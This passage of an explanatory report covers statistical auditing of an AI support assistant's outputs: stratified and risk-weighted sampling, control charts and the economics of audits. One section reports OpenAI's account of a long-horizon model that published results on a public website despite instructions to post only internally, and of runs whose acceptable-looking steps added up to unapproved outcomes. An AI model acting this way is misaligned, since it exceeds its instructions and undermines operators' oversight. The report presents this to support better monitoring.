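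JANUS uses the decoys to set a cut-off for the difference. If 4 of 200 decoys exceed a given cut-off, about 0.2 of 10 real properties (10 × 4/200) should exceed it by chance. If six real properties exceed it, the estimated share of false findings is 0.2/6, or about 3%. JANUS picks the lowest cut-off that keeps this share at 10% or less. It then repeats the comparison on the holdout set and reports a property only if the difference is in the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

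To test this, the researchers wrote 160 questions with a known source of difficulty. Each required Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to find a code in a document full of tables. The model answered 102 correctly. Its error rate was 65% when it needed three lookups to get from a project to the code, and 7.5% when it needed one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and four combinations that included it, so the five amount to one finding. It also confirmed that the model erred less often when the rows it needed came late in the tables.

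JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public test sets. In a separate analysis of one of them, the property that passed the decoy check had a difference of 36 points in the discovery set but only 5 in the holdout set, which shows how much chance selection can exaggerate a difference.

But these samples were too small to rule out moderate patterns. In simulations of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points in less than 10% of runs, and the difference had to be at least 36 points for it to succeed in about 80%. The decoys also did not improve on existing methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction from 1995 that is less strict than Bonferroni's, found the same six patterns in the table experiment. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, the procedure produced a false report in about 1.5% of runs, compared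 with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS.

An operator can therefore use the standard correction and copy the holdout check, but it would have to change the minimum difference. With a 10-point minimum, the company could never report that refund disputes go wrong eight times as often as general questions, because the two rates are only 3.5 points apart.

### Covering many types with few audits

A random sample can miss rare types of request. Saban tested whether spreading a small test budget across clusters of tasks gives a better picture of a model's weaknesses. The method takes at least three tasks from each cluster where possible and allocates the rest of the budget in proportion to cluster size. For each of the 18 models, Saban built the clusters from the other 17 models' failures, then used small samples to rank that model's weakest clusters. The table shows how well each ranking matched the true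 one, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Tasks tested | Random sample | Spread over the original test sets | Spread over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Using clusters helped a great deal with 50 tasks, but with 100 or more, spreading the tasks over the original test sets did slightly better. The drop from 0.81 to 0.74 as the sample doubled suggests that the peak was partly luck. The comparison also favours the clusters, because the target was a ranking of those same clusters and the other methods did not use them.

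The result supports setting a minimum number of audits per type when the budget is small compared with the number of types. The company has only four types and 4,000 audits, so a minimum would matter mainly for account actions.

### Tracking a type over time

Once the company knows a type's usual fault rate, it can watch for changes with a *p-chart*, a tool from factory quality control. The chart plots the measured fault rate for each period between two limits:

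p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the usual fault rate and n is the number of audits in the period. Suppose the company audits 100 refund disputes a week and plots the results every four weeks. With a usual rate of 4% and 400 audits, the standard error is 0.98 points and the upper limit is 4% + 3 × 0.98, or 6.9%. An alarm therefore takes 28 faults. If nothing has changed, that happens in about 0.3% of periods, or roughly once in 20 years.

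The formula gives too many false alarms when faults are rare. For 100 general questions with a usual rate of 0.5%, the upper limit is 2.6%, so three faults cross it. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is 1.4% in every period. The charting software from SAS, a statistics company, can also set limits from exact probabilities. Here an exact limit would require four faults and reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 0.17%.

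A p-chart is also slow to reveal moderate changes, because it uses only one period's results at a time. If the fault rate for refund disputes rises from 4% to 6%, the company has 900 more faults a month, which cost $180,000. Each four-week period has only about a 23% chance of crossing the limit, and the average wait for an alarm is about 18 weeks. For small shifts, *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, suggests charts that combine current and past results.

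A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess faults from week to week. From each week's count it subtracts a reference value, which JMP places by default halfway between the usual level and the level to detect. With 100 audits a week, the company expects 4 faults at the usual rate and 6 after the rise, so the reference value is 5:

new total = old total + faults this week − 5, or zero if that is negative.

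Setting the alarm at a total of 12 makes false alarms about as rare as on the p-chart. Suppose the weekly fault counts over eight weeks are 7, 4, 8, 6, 9, 5, 7 and 6. The total is then 2, 1, 4, 5, 9, 9, 11 and 12, so it reaches the alarm level in week eight. The p-chart would show 25 faults in the first four weeks and 27 in the next four, both below its limit of 28. On average, a CUSUM detects this rise in about 11 weeks.

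These calculations assume that only chance changes the measured rate while the assistant stays the same. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that in many areas, inconsistent labelling and shifts in topic caused more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error did. Labelling more items fixes neither problem. When an alert goes off, the Pinterest team relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rate has changed. The company could likewise have a second reviewer recheck the faults behind an alarm before attributing the change to the assistant.

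A fixed baseline can also go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists subgroup error rates among the things an operator can monitor this way, but warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift after release.

### When the mix of requests changes

To see how much a change in the mix of requests alone can move the overall fault rate, suppose refund disputes double from 4.5% to 9% of traffic and general questions fall by 4.5 percentage points.

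| Request type | Requests before | Requests after | Fault rate | Faults before | Faults after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 800,000 | 755,000 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 3,775 |
| Billing changes | 150,000 | 150,000 | 2% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Refund disputes | 45,000 | 90,000 | 4% | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Irreversible account actions | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | | 9,300 | 10,875 |

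The overall fault rate rose from 0.93% to 1.09%, though no type got worse. Even if every type's fault rate had fallen by a tenth, the overall rate would still have risen, to 0.98%. A manager who watched only the overall rate would then have blamed the team for doing worse when it had improved on every type of request.

To separate the two effects, the company can split the change in the overall rate into two sums over all types:

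effect of the mix = sum of (new share − old share) × old fault rate

effect of performance = sum of new share × (new fault rate − old fault rate).

In the table, the change in mix accounts for the whole increase: 0.045 × (4% − 0.5%), or about 0.16 points. The company can also apply each month's fault rates to a fixed mix of requests and report the result beside the actual rate. It needs both figures because a change in mix can cause harm. The extra refund disputes raise the monthly loss from $1.53 million to about $1.89 million, so they may justify more checking even though the assistant is no worse.

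The same effect can reverse a comparison between groups, a reversal statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) applies a similar breakdown to a well-known set of university admissions data, in which women's overall admission rate was 30.35%, about 14 points below men's. The paper attributes the gap to women and men applying to different departments, not to admission decisions within departments.

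The usefulness of this breakdown depends on how the types are defined. If refund disputes become more complicated, their fault rate will rise because the mix of cases within the type has changed, but the formulas will count the rise as worse performance. A type's average can also hide a fault that affects only one group of customers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses both problems with a two-stage test. The test first looks for any subgroup whose results have become unacceptably worse, then checks whether the decline comes from a change in the cases or in how the model handles them.

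### Faults that fit no category

Many errors fall into a few recognisable kinds, but even a good set of categories covers only the differences that somebody thought to track. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters for recurring mistakes. For one small model writing MLIR, a language used inside compilers, three filters caught about half of all errors, but all 20 together caught only about three quarters.

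The company can estimate what share of the assistant's faults are of kinds that reviewers haven't yet seen, if reviewers record the kind of mistake as well as the request type. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this share is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once divided by the number of faults found. If a month's 37 faults include nine kinds that appeared once, about 9/37, or 24%, of the assistant's faults are of kinds not seen that month. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact version, in which the expected unseen share after F draws equals the expected number of kinds seen once in F + 1 draws, divided by F + 1. This holds for random draws from a source that doesn't change, so faults from targeted audits would distort the estimate.

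New abilities can bring new kinds of fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model published results on a public website although its instructions were to post them only in an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

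In some of these runs, each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A company that sorted and audited single actions would have had no category for such a fault. OpenAI doesn't give the number of incidents or runs, so readers can't tell from its account how common these faults were.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examined 22 incidents over eight weeks in a much smaller system, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In each incident, the system was failing while all automated indicators looked normal. In one, an error message ended up among the assistant's source material, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at another company. A person reading the results as an ordinary user discovered roughly 70% of the failures, while thousands of automated tests discovered almost none.

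The 70% is a rough figure from one system, and the person who ran it classified the incidents with help from an AI model. The study also excluded problems that tests caught before they became silent failures, which partly explains the near-zero score for tests. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the system's daily automated checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered the cause.

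*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) describes an attempt to automate a human reader's work with a set of fixed rules, which caught all six examples of known patterns and none of four new ones. The test was very small, but it supports giving some human reviewers the whole output and an open question, such as whether a customer would be satisfied with it, in addition to a checklist of known faults. The company can then record anything unusual under "other" and create a new category when similar cases accumulate.

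Reading outputs doesn't reveal every failure. Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, 16 had left no faulty text to find. In one of the earlier incidents, a daily job had never run because nobody had added it to the schedule. A user may notice that a report is missing, but a sample of outputs can't include it. To find such failures, the company has to compare its list of requests with its list of outputs and investigate any request that has no match.

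## Choosing which outputs to audit

After sorting its traffic into request types, an operator must decide how many outputs of each type to audit. That choice affects how many faults the company's 4,000 monthly audits find and how precisely they measure the overall fault rate.

### Dividing the audits among request types

When reviewers sample each type separately, the company multiplies each type's measured fault rate by that type's share of traffic and adds up the results to get the overall rate. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. The squared standard error of the overall rate is

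sum over all types of W² × p × (1 − p) / n,

where W is the type's share of traffic, p is its fault rate and n is the number of audits it gets.

*Equal allocation* gives every type the same n. According to the university course notes *Stratified Sampling*, it suits comparisons between types but measures the overall average less precisely than other rules. *Proportional allocation* sets n to the total number of audits times W, so the sample has the same mix of types as the traffic. When the types are large, its error is never greater than a simple random sample's.

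*Neyman allocation* minimises the error in the overall rate for a given number of audits:

n = total audits × (W × S) / (sum of W × S over all types),

where S is the standard deviation of a single audit result, or √(p × (1 − p)). Alexander Chuprov worked out the rule in 1923, and Jerzy Neyman rediscovered it in 1934. For general questions, W × S is 0.8 × 0.0705, or 0.056. The sum over all four types is 0.088, so general questions get about 64% of the audits.

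*Risk-weighted allocation* replaces S with a measure of risk. If that measure is the fault rate, each type gets audits in proportion to the number of faults it produces.

The table applies these rules to the assistant, using its true fault rates, and adds a sample of account actions alone.

| Allocation | General questions | Billing changes | Refund disputes | Account actions | Faults found | 95% margin on overall rate |
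|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3,200 | 600 | 180 | 20 | 37 | ±0.30 points |
| Neyman | 2,570 | 960 | 400 | 70 | 55 | ±0.27 points |
| Risk-weighted | 1,720 | 1,290 | 775 | 215 | 87 | ±0.30 points |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 165 | ±0.38 points |
| Account actions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 400 | none |

Neyman allocation cuts the squared standard error by only about 15% compared with proportional allocation, which is worth about 600 audits, or $2,500 a month. The gain is small because S, the standard deviation within a stratum, grows roughly with the square root of the fault rate. Account actions go wrong 20 times as often as general questions, but their S is only about four times as large, and they make up 0.5% of traffic.

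Other studies have found similarly modest gains from varying the review rate between groups. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs when an AI model also rates every item. Varying the rate saved at most 12.9% of the reviews in its example, even though the model predicted human ratings well in one group and poorly in the other. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and checked 200 of them. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional and 2.41 with Neyman.

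### When the company has to guess the fault rates

Neyman allocation requires the fault rates, which the company is trying to measure. The *Stratified Sampling* notes warn that poor guesses of these rates can make it less accurate than a simple random sample. Suppose the company starts with 100 audits of each type and puts the results into the formula. There is a 61% chance that the 100 general questions contain no fault. S would then be zero, and the formula would give general questions no further audits. The company would treat all 800,000 as faultless and report an overall rate of about 0.53%, when the true rate is 0.93%.

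*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proposes a method that avoids this problem. Before each audit, a program randomly draws a value of S for each type from the range that is plausible given the results so far. It then picks the type where one more audit would reduce the error most if those values were right. A type with few audits has a wide range, so the program sometimes draws a high value for it and picks it again. On a set of online comments, the method's squared error stayed within about 8% of the ideal allocation's. Methods that relied on a small first sample could do more than ten times worse.

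The company could also use proportional allocation, which requires no guesses and loses little precision. Another simple precaution is never to enter a fault rate of zero.

### The best allocation depends on what the company measures

The best allocation for one quantity "may be far from optimal" for others, according to the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*. If the company wants to measure its monthly loss from faults, and each fault costs the amount listed for its type, it has to multiply S by that amount. The allocation then becomes about 185 general questions, 690 billing changes, 1,155 refund disputes and 1,970 account actions.

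| Neyman allocation for | Margin on the fault rate | Margin on the monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| The fault rate | ±0.27 points | ±$720,000 |
| The monthly loss | ±0.83 points | ±$170,000 |

The true loss is $1.53 million, so the sample that best estimates the fault rate is of little use for estimating how much money the faults cost.

If some audits cost more than others, the rule also divides W × S by the square root of the cost per audit. If an audit of an account action cost $16 and the others still cost $4, the best allocation for estimating the fault rate would include about 34 account actions instead of 70.

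### Measuring faults and finding them

The sample that finds the most faults is not the best one for measuring the fault rate. Neyman allocation finds 55 faults, while auditing only account actions finds 400 but leaves the other 99.5% of traffic unchecked. From that audit alone, the overall fault rate could be anywhere from 0.05%, if every other output is sound, to 99.55%, if every other output is faulty.

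The conflict is milder than these extremes suggest. Risk-weighted allocation finds more than twice as many faults as proportional allocation, with almost the same margin. If audits are allocated in proportion to the number of faults in each type, the squared standard error is always P × (1 − P) / n, where P is the overall fault rate and n is the total number of audits. This is also the formula for a simple random sample, so the company can find more faults without losing precision until it goes beyond this allocation. Equal allocation goes beyond it, finding 165 faults with a margin about a quarter wider.

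Researchers who test AI models before release face the same choice. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) distinguishes its goal, finding failures that a first round of testing missed, from using a test budget to estimate performance. It therefore examines how to choose which requests to run again among those that have not yet failed.

An operator can use other cues besides the request type to find faults. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, list several and give a weakness for each. Runs that are unusually slow or use many tools may have nothing wrong with them. Complaints miss the problems that users don't report. A program that flags likely failures favours the kinds it already recognises. Husain and Shankar advise operators to explore widely at first and rely more on these cues as they learn,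 but to keep some random outputs in every batch. They give no figures for how well each method works.

### A split design

The simplest way to serve both purposes is to divide the budget. Suppose the company draws 1,000 audits at random from all traffic and another 3,000 at random from account actions. It would find about nine faults in the first group and about 300 in the second. It can estimate the overall fault rate to within 0.60 percentage points from the first group alone.

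The company finds eight times as many faults as it would with 4,000 random audits, but its margin of error doubles. Reviewers read three fifths of the account actions, so the company also learns their fault rate to within 0.7 points. Adding this result to the overall estimate narrows the margin only from 0.60 to 0.58 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the other 99.5% of traffic.

The design measures the fault rate for refund disputes imprecisely, even though these disputes cost the company $360,000 a month. The 1,000 random audits include only about 45 refund disputes, with perhaps two faults among them, so the company would know the rate only to within about 6 percentage points.

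The company also has to report the two groups separately. Dividing all 309 faults by all 4,000 audits gives 7.7%, more than eight times the true rate.

### Sampling weights

Operators can avoid that mistake, and still use every audit, by giving each audited output a *sampling weight*, which is one divided by the output's chance of being audited. The weight is roughly the number of outputs that the audited one represents. With equal allocation, reviewers audit 1,000 of 800,000 general questions, so each audited question represents 800, while each audited account action represents only five.

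| Request type | Audits | Faults found | Weight | Faults found × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1,000 | 5 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Billing changes | 1,000 | 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Refund disputes | 1,000 | 40 | 45 | 1,800 |
| Account actions | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| All | 4,000 | 165 | | 9,300 |

The fault rate appears to be 165 / 4,000, or 4.1%, without weights, but the correct weighted rate is 9,300 / 1,000,000, or 0.93%.

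The same idea works when every output has its own chance of selection. The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*, which dates from 1943, estimates a total as

(1 / n) × sum of (y / p),

where n is the number of draws, y is the result for the item drawn, and p is the chance of picking that item on any one draw. For audits, y is 1 for a fault and 0 for a sound output, and dividing the total by the number of outputs gives the fault rate. The estimate is right on average because an item with twice the chance turns up twice as often but counts half as much each time.

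Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* give the example of a surveyor who wants to know how many palm trees are on 100 islands with a total area of 100 square miles. The surveyor picks four islands with chances proportional to their size, and one island comes up twice.

| Island drawn | Area in square miles | Chance per draw | Trees | Trees / chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 14 | 1,400 |
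| 29 | 5 | 0.05 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 29 again | 5 | 0.05 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.02 | 25 | 1,250 |

The estimated total is the average of the last column, 1,162.5 trees. A surveyor who ignored the islands' different chances of selection would multiply the average of 34.75 trees per island by 100 and get 3,475, which is too high because large islands are more likely to be in the sample. The four estimates are close together because the number of trees on an island is roughly proportional to its area. If it were exactly proportional, every draw would give the right total.

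The formula assumes that the same item can be drawn more than once. The 1952 *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* also covers samples without repeats, and divides each result by the item's chance of being included in the sample. At an audit rate of 0.4% the two methods give nearly the same answer, but an operator that reads three fifths of the outputs of one type without repeats should use Horvitz–Thompson.

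### Weighting each draw by risk

If an operator weights the audit results, it can audit some outputs with a higher probability than others. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a method for choosing the probabilities that minimise the error at a fixed cost. If all audits cost the same, the best audit probability for measuring the fault rate is proportional to the square root of the output's probability of being faulty, so an output that is four times as likely to be faulty should be twice as likely to be audited.

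The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and selects others by risk to collect unpaid tax. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency to test whether one sample could do both. They took returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had already audited at random, and had several methods choose 600 a year from more than 10,000. Each method had to find unreported tax and estimate the average amount across all returns.

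One risk-weighted method predicts the unreported amount on each tax return and sorts the returns into bins by a score based on that prediction. It then picks a bin, favouring those with high scores, and draws a return from it at random. Every return's chance of selection is known, so the method can weight the results.

| Method | Unreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the error |
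|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Split design, estimate from its random part | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Risk-weighted draw | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Risk-weighted draw, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most money. But those audits included too few ordinary returns, and a model trained on them gave an estimate of the average that was off by 16.4%. A split design, which made some of the audits random, cut this error to 6.1%. The risk-weighted draw found almost as much money with almost no average error, and its estimates varied less than those of the split design. They still varied about twice as much as estimates from purely random audits, so the method reduces the tradeoff between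 finding money and estimating the average but doesn't remove it.

The IRS has 500 pieces of information about each return, and the amount of unreported tax varies enormously from return to return. An operator with weaker cues about which outputs are risky should expect to gain less from risk-weighting. A split design is also easier to run and explain, which may matter more to a small team than a somewhat steadier estimate.

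### Pinterest's daily sample

The fullest public account of a risk-weighted sample in daily use describes how Pinterest measures the number of views that go to rule-breaking content. That content comes from users rather than a chatbot, but the sampling problem is the same as the assistant's because violations are rare and there is far too much content to check.

Pinterest already has models that score content for risk, which it uses to enforce its rules. Dobi and colleagues describe how these scores steer the daily draw. Each item gets a weight of

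views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1. An item with twice the views or twice the score therefore has about twice the chance. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and an item without a score gets a stand-in value such as the day's median.

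To draw the sample, a program gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(U) divided by the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights are therefore more likely to be chosen. The program has to store only the current sample as it goes through tens of millions of items.

The score never serves as a label. An AI model reads each sampled item together with the written rule and decides whether the item breaks it, and people check a random part of these labels. The estimate then undoes the effect of the score:

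share of views = sum of (views × label / chance) / sum of (views / chance),

where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Because the chance is itself proportional to views times score, the views cancel and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1 / score.

Suppose a sample has 100 items that scored 0.8, including 20 violations, and 100 items that scored 0.1, including one violation. The raw share of violations is 21/200, or 10.5%. Each high-scoring item should count an eighth as much as a low-scoring one, so the weighted share is 3.1%.

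Pinterest uses the same formula for the many breakdowns it takes from its one daily sample. To get the rate for one country, an analyst includes only that country's views. The site's logs give exact total views for many segments, so analysts often need the sample only to estimate how many of those views went to violations.

Over a year of daily runs, Dobi and colleagues compared this method with sampling by views alone.

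| Policy area | Increase in the share of violations in the sample | Labels a day | Smallest change reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The last column shows changes relative to the usual level, so in area A a rise from 1% to 1.06% would count. "Reliably" means that a comparison of two seven-day averages has an 80% chance of detecting the change. The calculation assumes that errors on different days are independent, which Dobi and colleagues treat as a best case. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how many labels they would need to match this precision.

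The company in the example can't come close to it. With 4,000 random audits a month, the overall fault rate would have to rise from 0.93% to about 1.6% before a comparison of two months had an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Pinterest can afford so many labels because an AI model makes them. At the example company's $4 an audit, even 10,000 audits a day would cost $1.2 million a month.

### Effective sample size

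Uneven weights usually have a cost, because a few audits with large weights can dominate the result. The *effective sample size* is the number of simple random audits that would give the same precision. Leslie Kish's approximation from 1965 needs only the weights:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If all 4,000 weights are equal, this gives 4,000. With equal allocation, where the weights run from 5 to 800, it gives about 1,500.

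Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to where the faults are, but a good audit sample is designed to violate that assumption. Equal allocation actually gives the same margin as about 2,490 random audits. For Neyman allocation, Kish's formula gives about 3,600, which makes it look worse than a random sample, but its actual margin matches that of about 4,790 random audits. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about extreme weights but poor for choosing between allocations.

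Dobi and colleagues show how extreme weights can make an estimate much less precise. They simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000 with different values of γ. At γ = 0, sampling ignores the score. Raising γ to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. At γ = 2 the interval was about 15% narrower than at γ = 1, but Kish's effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels. At γ = 4, 20% of the sample were violations, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. A few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated every estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

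### When the risk score is wrong

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights depend only on each item's chance of selection, which the operator knows exactly. Dobi and colleagues tested this by making the simulated scores worse at separating violations from other content.

| Quality of the score | Average error, relative to the true rate | Width of the interval | Violations in the sample | Kish's effective sample size, as a share of labels |
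|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 43% |
| Moderately worse | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% | 43% |
| Much worse | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% | 49% |

Even the worst of these scores was better than none, since ignoring the score made the interval about 1.85 times as wide as the original. Kish's effective sample size rose slightly despite the problem, so Pinterest's staff also watch the number of violations in the sample. When Pinterest updates the model that produces the scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that their estimates agree within the margin of error.

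Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where AI models' ratings helped choose which items people should label. They made all the ratings too high, gave the models shared errors, or reversed a signal that all the models relied on for about 8% of the items. Their confidence sequences remained valid each time because validity depended on the random draw, not on the ratings' accuracy.

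### Why every type needs some random audits

Weights can't correct for outputs that had no chance of selection. If the company stops auditing general questions because their record is good, its estimate will miss the 4,000 faults a month that they contain. Kim and colleagues state that their method of targeting a model's weak points gives an unbiased estimate only if every case that could fail has some chance of being drawn.

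A tiny chance of being audited satisfies that condition but makes the estimate erratic. Suppose a risk score reduces the chance of an audit to 1 in 100,000 for some general questions. In most months, reviewers find no faults among them and the estimate is a little too low. When reviewers find one, it counts as 100,000 faults and adds 10 percentage points to the overall rate.

To remedy this, Kim and colleagues use *defensive sampling*, which mixes ordinary random draws with the targeted ones. If 1,000 of the company's 4,000 audits are random draws from all traffic, every output has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of an audit. A single fault can then count as at most 1,000 faults, or 0.1 points. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses a similar mixture to check labels in 300 groups. It makes 40% of its draws in proportion to group size, 30% by a rule that guarantees each group a minimum chance,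 and 30% where a check should reduce the error most.

For the assistant, the company can set a *random floor*, a minimum rate of random audits for every request type, however good that type's record. It can base the minimum on what it wants a clean result to show. By the rule of three, 300 audits without a fault imply a fault rate below about 1%. A floor of 300 audits a month for each of the four types costs $4,800, or 30% of the budget.

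If the company uses the rest of its checks on account actions, it audits 300 general questions, 300 billing changes, 300 refund disputes and 3,100 account actions. It finds about 330 faults, slightly more than with the split design, but the margin of error on the overall rate is 0.69 points instead of 0.60. In return, the margin for refund disputes shrinks from about 6 points to 2.2.

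## What audits cost and when a higher rate pays

So far the company has only had to divide a fixed budget of 4,000 audits a month. Whether it should buy more depends on what the audits are for. They can correct faults, measure a fault rate or keep a supplier careful, and each use brings in money differently.

### Audits that correct faults

An audit meant to correct faults pays for itself on average if

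fault rate × loss per fault × chance of fixing the fault in time > cost of the audit.

The *break-even fault rate* is the rate at which an audit costs as much as the loss it is expected to prevent. It equals the cost of an audit divided by (loss per fault × chance of fixing the fault in time). If auditing a refund dispute costs $4, each fault loses $200, and the company fixes 80% of the faults its reviewers find in time to prevent the loss, the break-even rate is $4 / ($200 × 0.8), or 2.5%.

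| Request type | Fault rate | Break-even rate | Monthly cost of auditing every output | Monthly loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.5% | 100% | $3,200,000 | $16,000 |
| Billing changes | 2% | 10% | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Refund disputes | 4% | 2.5% | $180,000 | $288,000 |
| Irreversible account actions | 10% | 0.25% | $20,000 | $800,000 |

It therefore pays to audit every refund dispute and account action, but not every billing change or general question. Auditing all of the first two types would take 50,000 audits a month, or about 62 reviewers instead of five. These audits would cost $200,000 and avoid losses of nearly $1.1 million.

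If the company can't hire anyone, it should use all its correction audits on account actions. Auditing an account action avoids $160 on average, compared with $6.40 for a refund dispute.

The case for auditing account actions depends much less on the chance of a timely fix. That chance may be far below 80% for accounts closed for good, but the audits would still pay for themselves if they saved only 3% of the loss. Audits of refund disputes stop paying for themselves once the chance falls below 50%.

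Fixing a fault also costs money. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system, and it counts the costs of using the AI, checking its work, and redoing the task whenever the check reveals an error. If redoing a refund decision costs $20, the 1,800 faults that reviewers find each month add $36,000 in costs, and the net gain from auditing every dispute falls from $108,000 to $72,000.

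The table also includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a wrong billing change costs the company $50 and costs the customer another $250 that the company doesn't have to pay. If both losses are counted, the break-even rate falls from 10% to about 1.7%, and auditing every billing change would be worth its cost, but the company has no financial reason to do it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) examines whether owners of AI systems spend too little on verification, and models an owner who divides money between AI capacity and checking while taking the general level of risk as given.

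### Why the rule gives all or nothing

Under this rule, the company audits either every output of a type or none. If auditing a refund dispute is worth $6.40 on average and costs $4, the same is true of the next audit, so the formula gives the company no reason to stop partway.

Factories have used the same rule for decades. W. Edwards Deming, an authority on quality control, set it out in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one (Baudin, 2017). If the share of defective pieces is above that figure, the factory should inspect every piece, and otherwise none. The assumptions listed in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* include that every finished product is tested and fails if the part is defective. The company has no such final test, so its version of the rule must include the chance of fixing the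 fault in time.

The rule also assumes that the outputs look alike before the audit. Suppose a cue marks 7,500 of the 150,000 billing changes, and these contain 1,200 of the 3,000 faults. Their fault rate is 16%, above the 10% break-even rate, and auditing them costs $30,000 and avoids $48,000 in losses. The company then applies the all-or-nothing rule to each group separately, auditing all of the marked changes, which are 5% of the total, and none of the rest.

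An intermediate rate can also make sense when each extra audit costs more than the last, for instance because reviewers work overtime. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* assumes that costs rise this way and that the first bit of verification costs almost nothing, so in its model an owner whose AI agent diverts resources always buys some verification. If every audit costs a flat $4, the company may be right not to audit at all.

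In practice, when a company audits only some outputs, the reason is usually limited capacity or another purpose of auditing, such as estimating a fault rate or keeping a supplier careful. Once the company knows the fault rate well enough, it learns little from more audits of the same type, and a moderate chance of discovery may be enough to keep the supplier careful.

### What information is worth

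An audit that only measures the fault rate is worth paying for if its result could change a decision. Auditing every refund dispute makes sense only if the fault rate is above the break-even point of 2.5%. With 300 audits, the company would measure 4%, plus or minus 2.2 points, so the true rate could still be below 2.5%. Another 700 audits would cost $2,800 and narrow the margin to 1.2 points, enough to put the rate above break-even. Wrongly deciding not to audit every dispute would cost $108,000 a month.

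Billing changes raise the different question of whether the assistant should handle them at all. Suppose each automated change saves the company $1.20 compared with having staff make it, after allowing for the staff's own mistakes. At a fault rate of 2%, faults cost an average of $1.00 per change, so automation gains 20 cents a change, or $30,000 a month. If the rate rises to 4%, faults cost $2.00 per change, and automation loses 80 cents a change, or $120,000 for each month the company fails to notice. By comparison, 400 audits cost $1,600.

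That comparison overstates the audits' value, because the rate may not have risen and the sample may be misleading. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any month that the rate has risen to 4%, and the company hands billing changes back to staff for a month if the audits find too many faults. The best threshold for doing so is 13 faults in 400 audits, or 25 in 800.

| Audits a month | Chance of noticing a rise | Chance of a false alarm | Average value a month | Cost |
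|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 81% | 6% | $8,100 | $1,600 |
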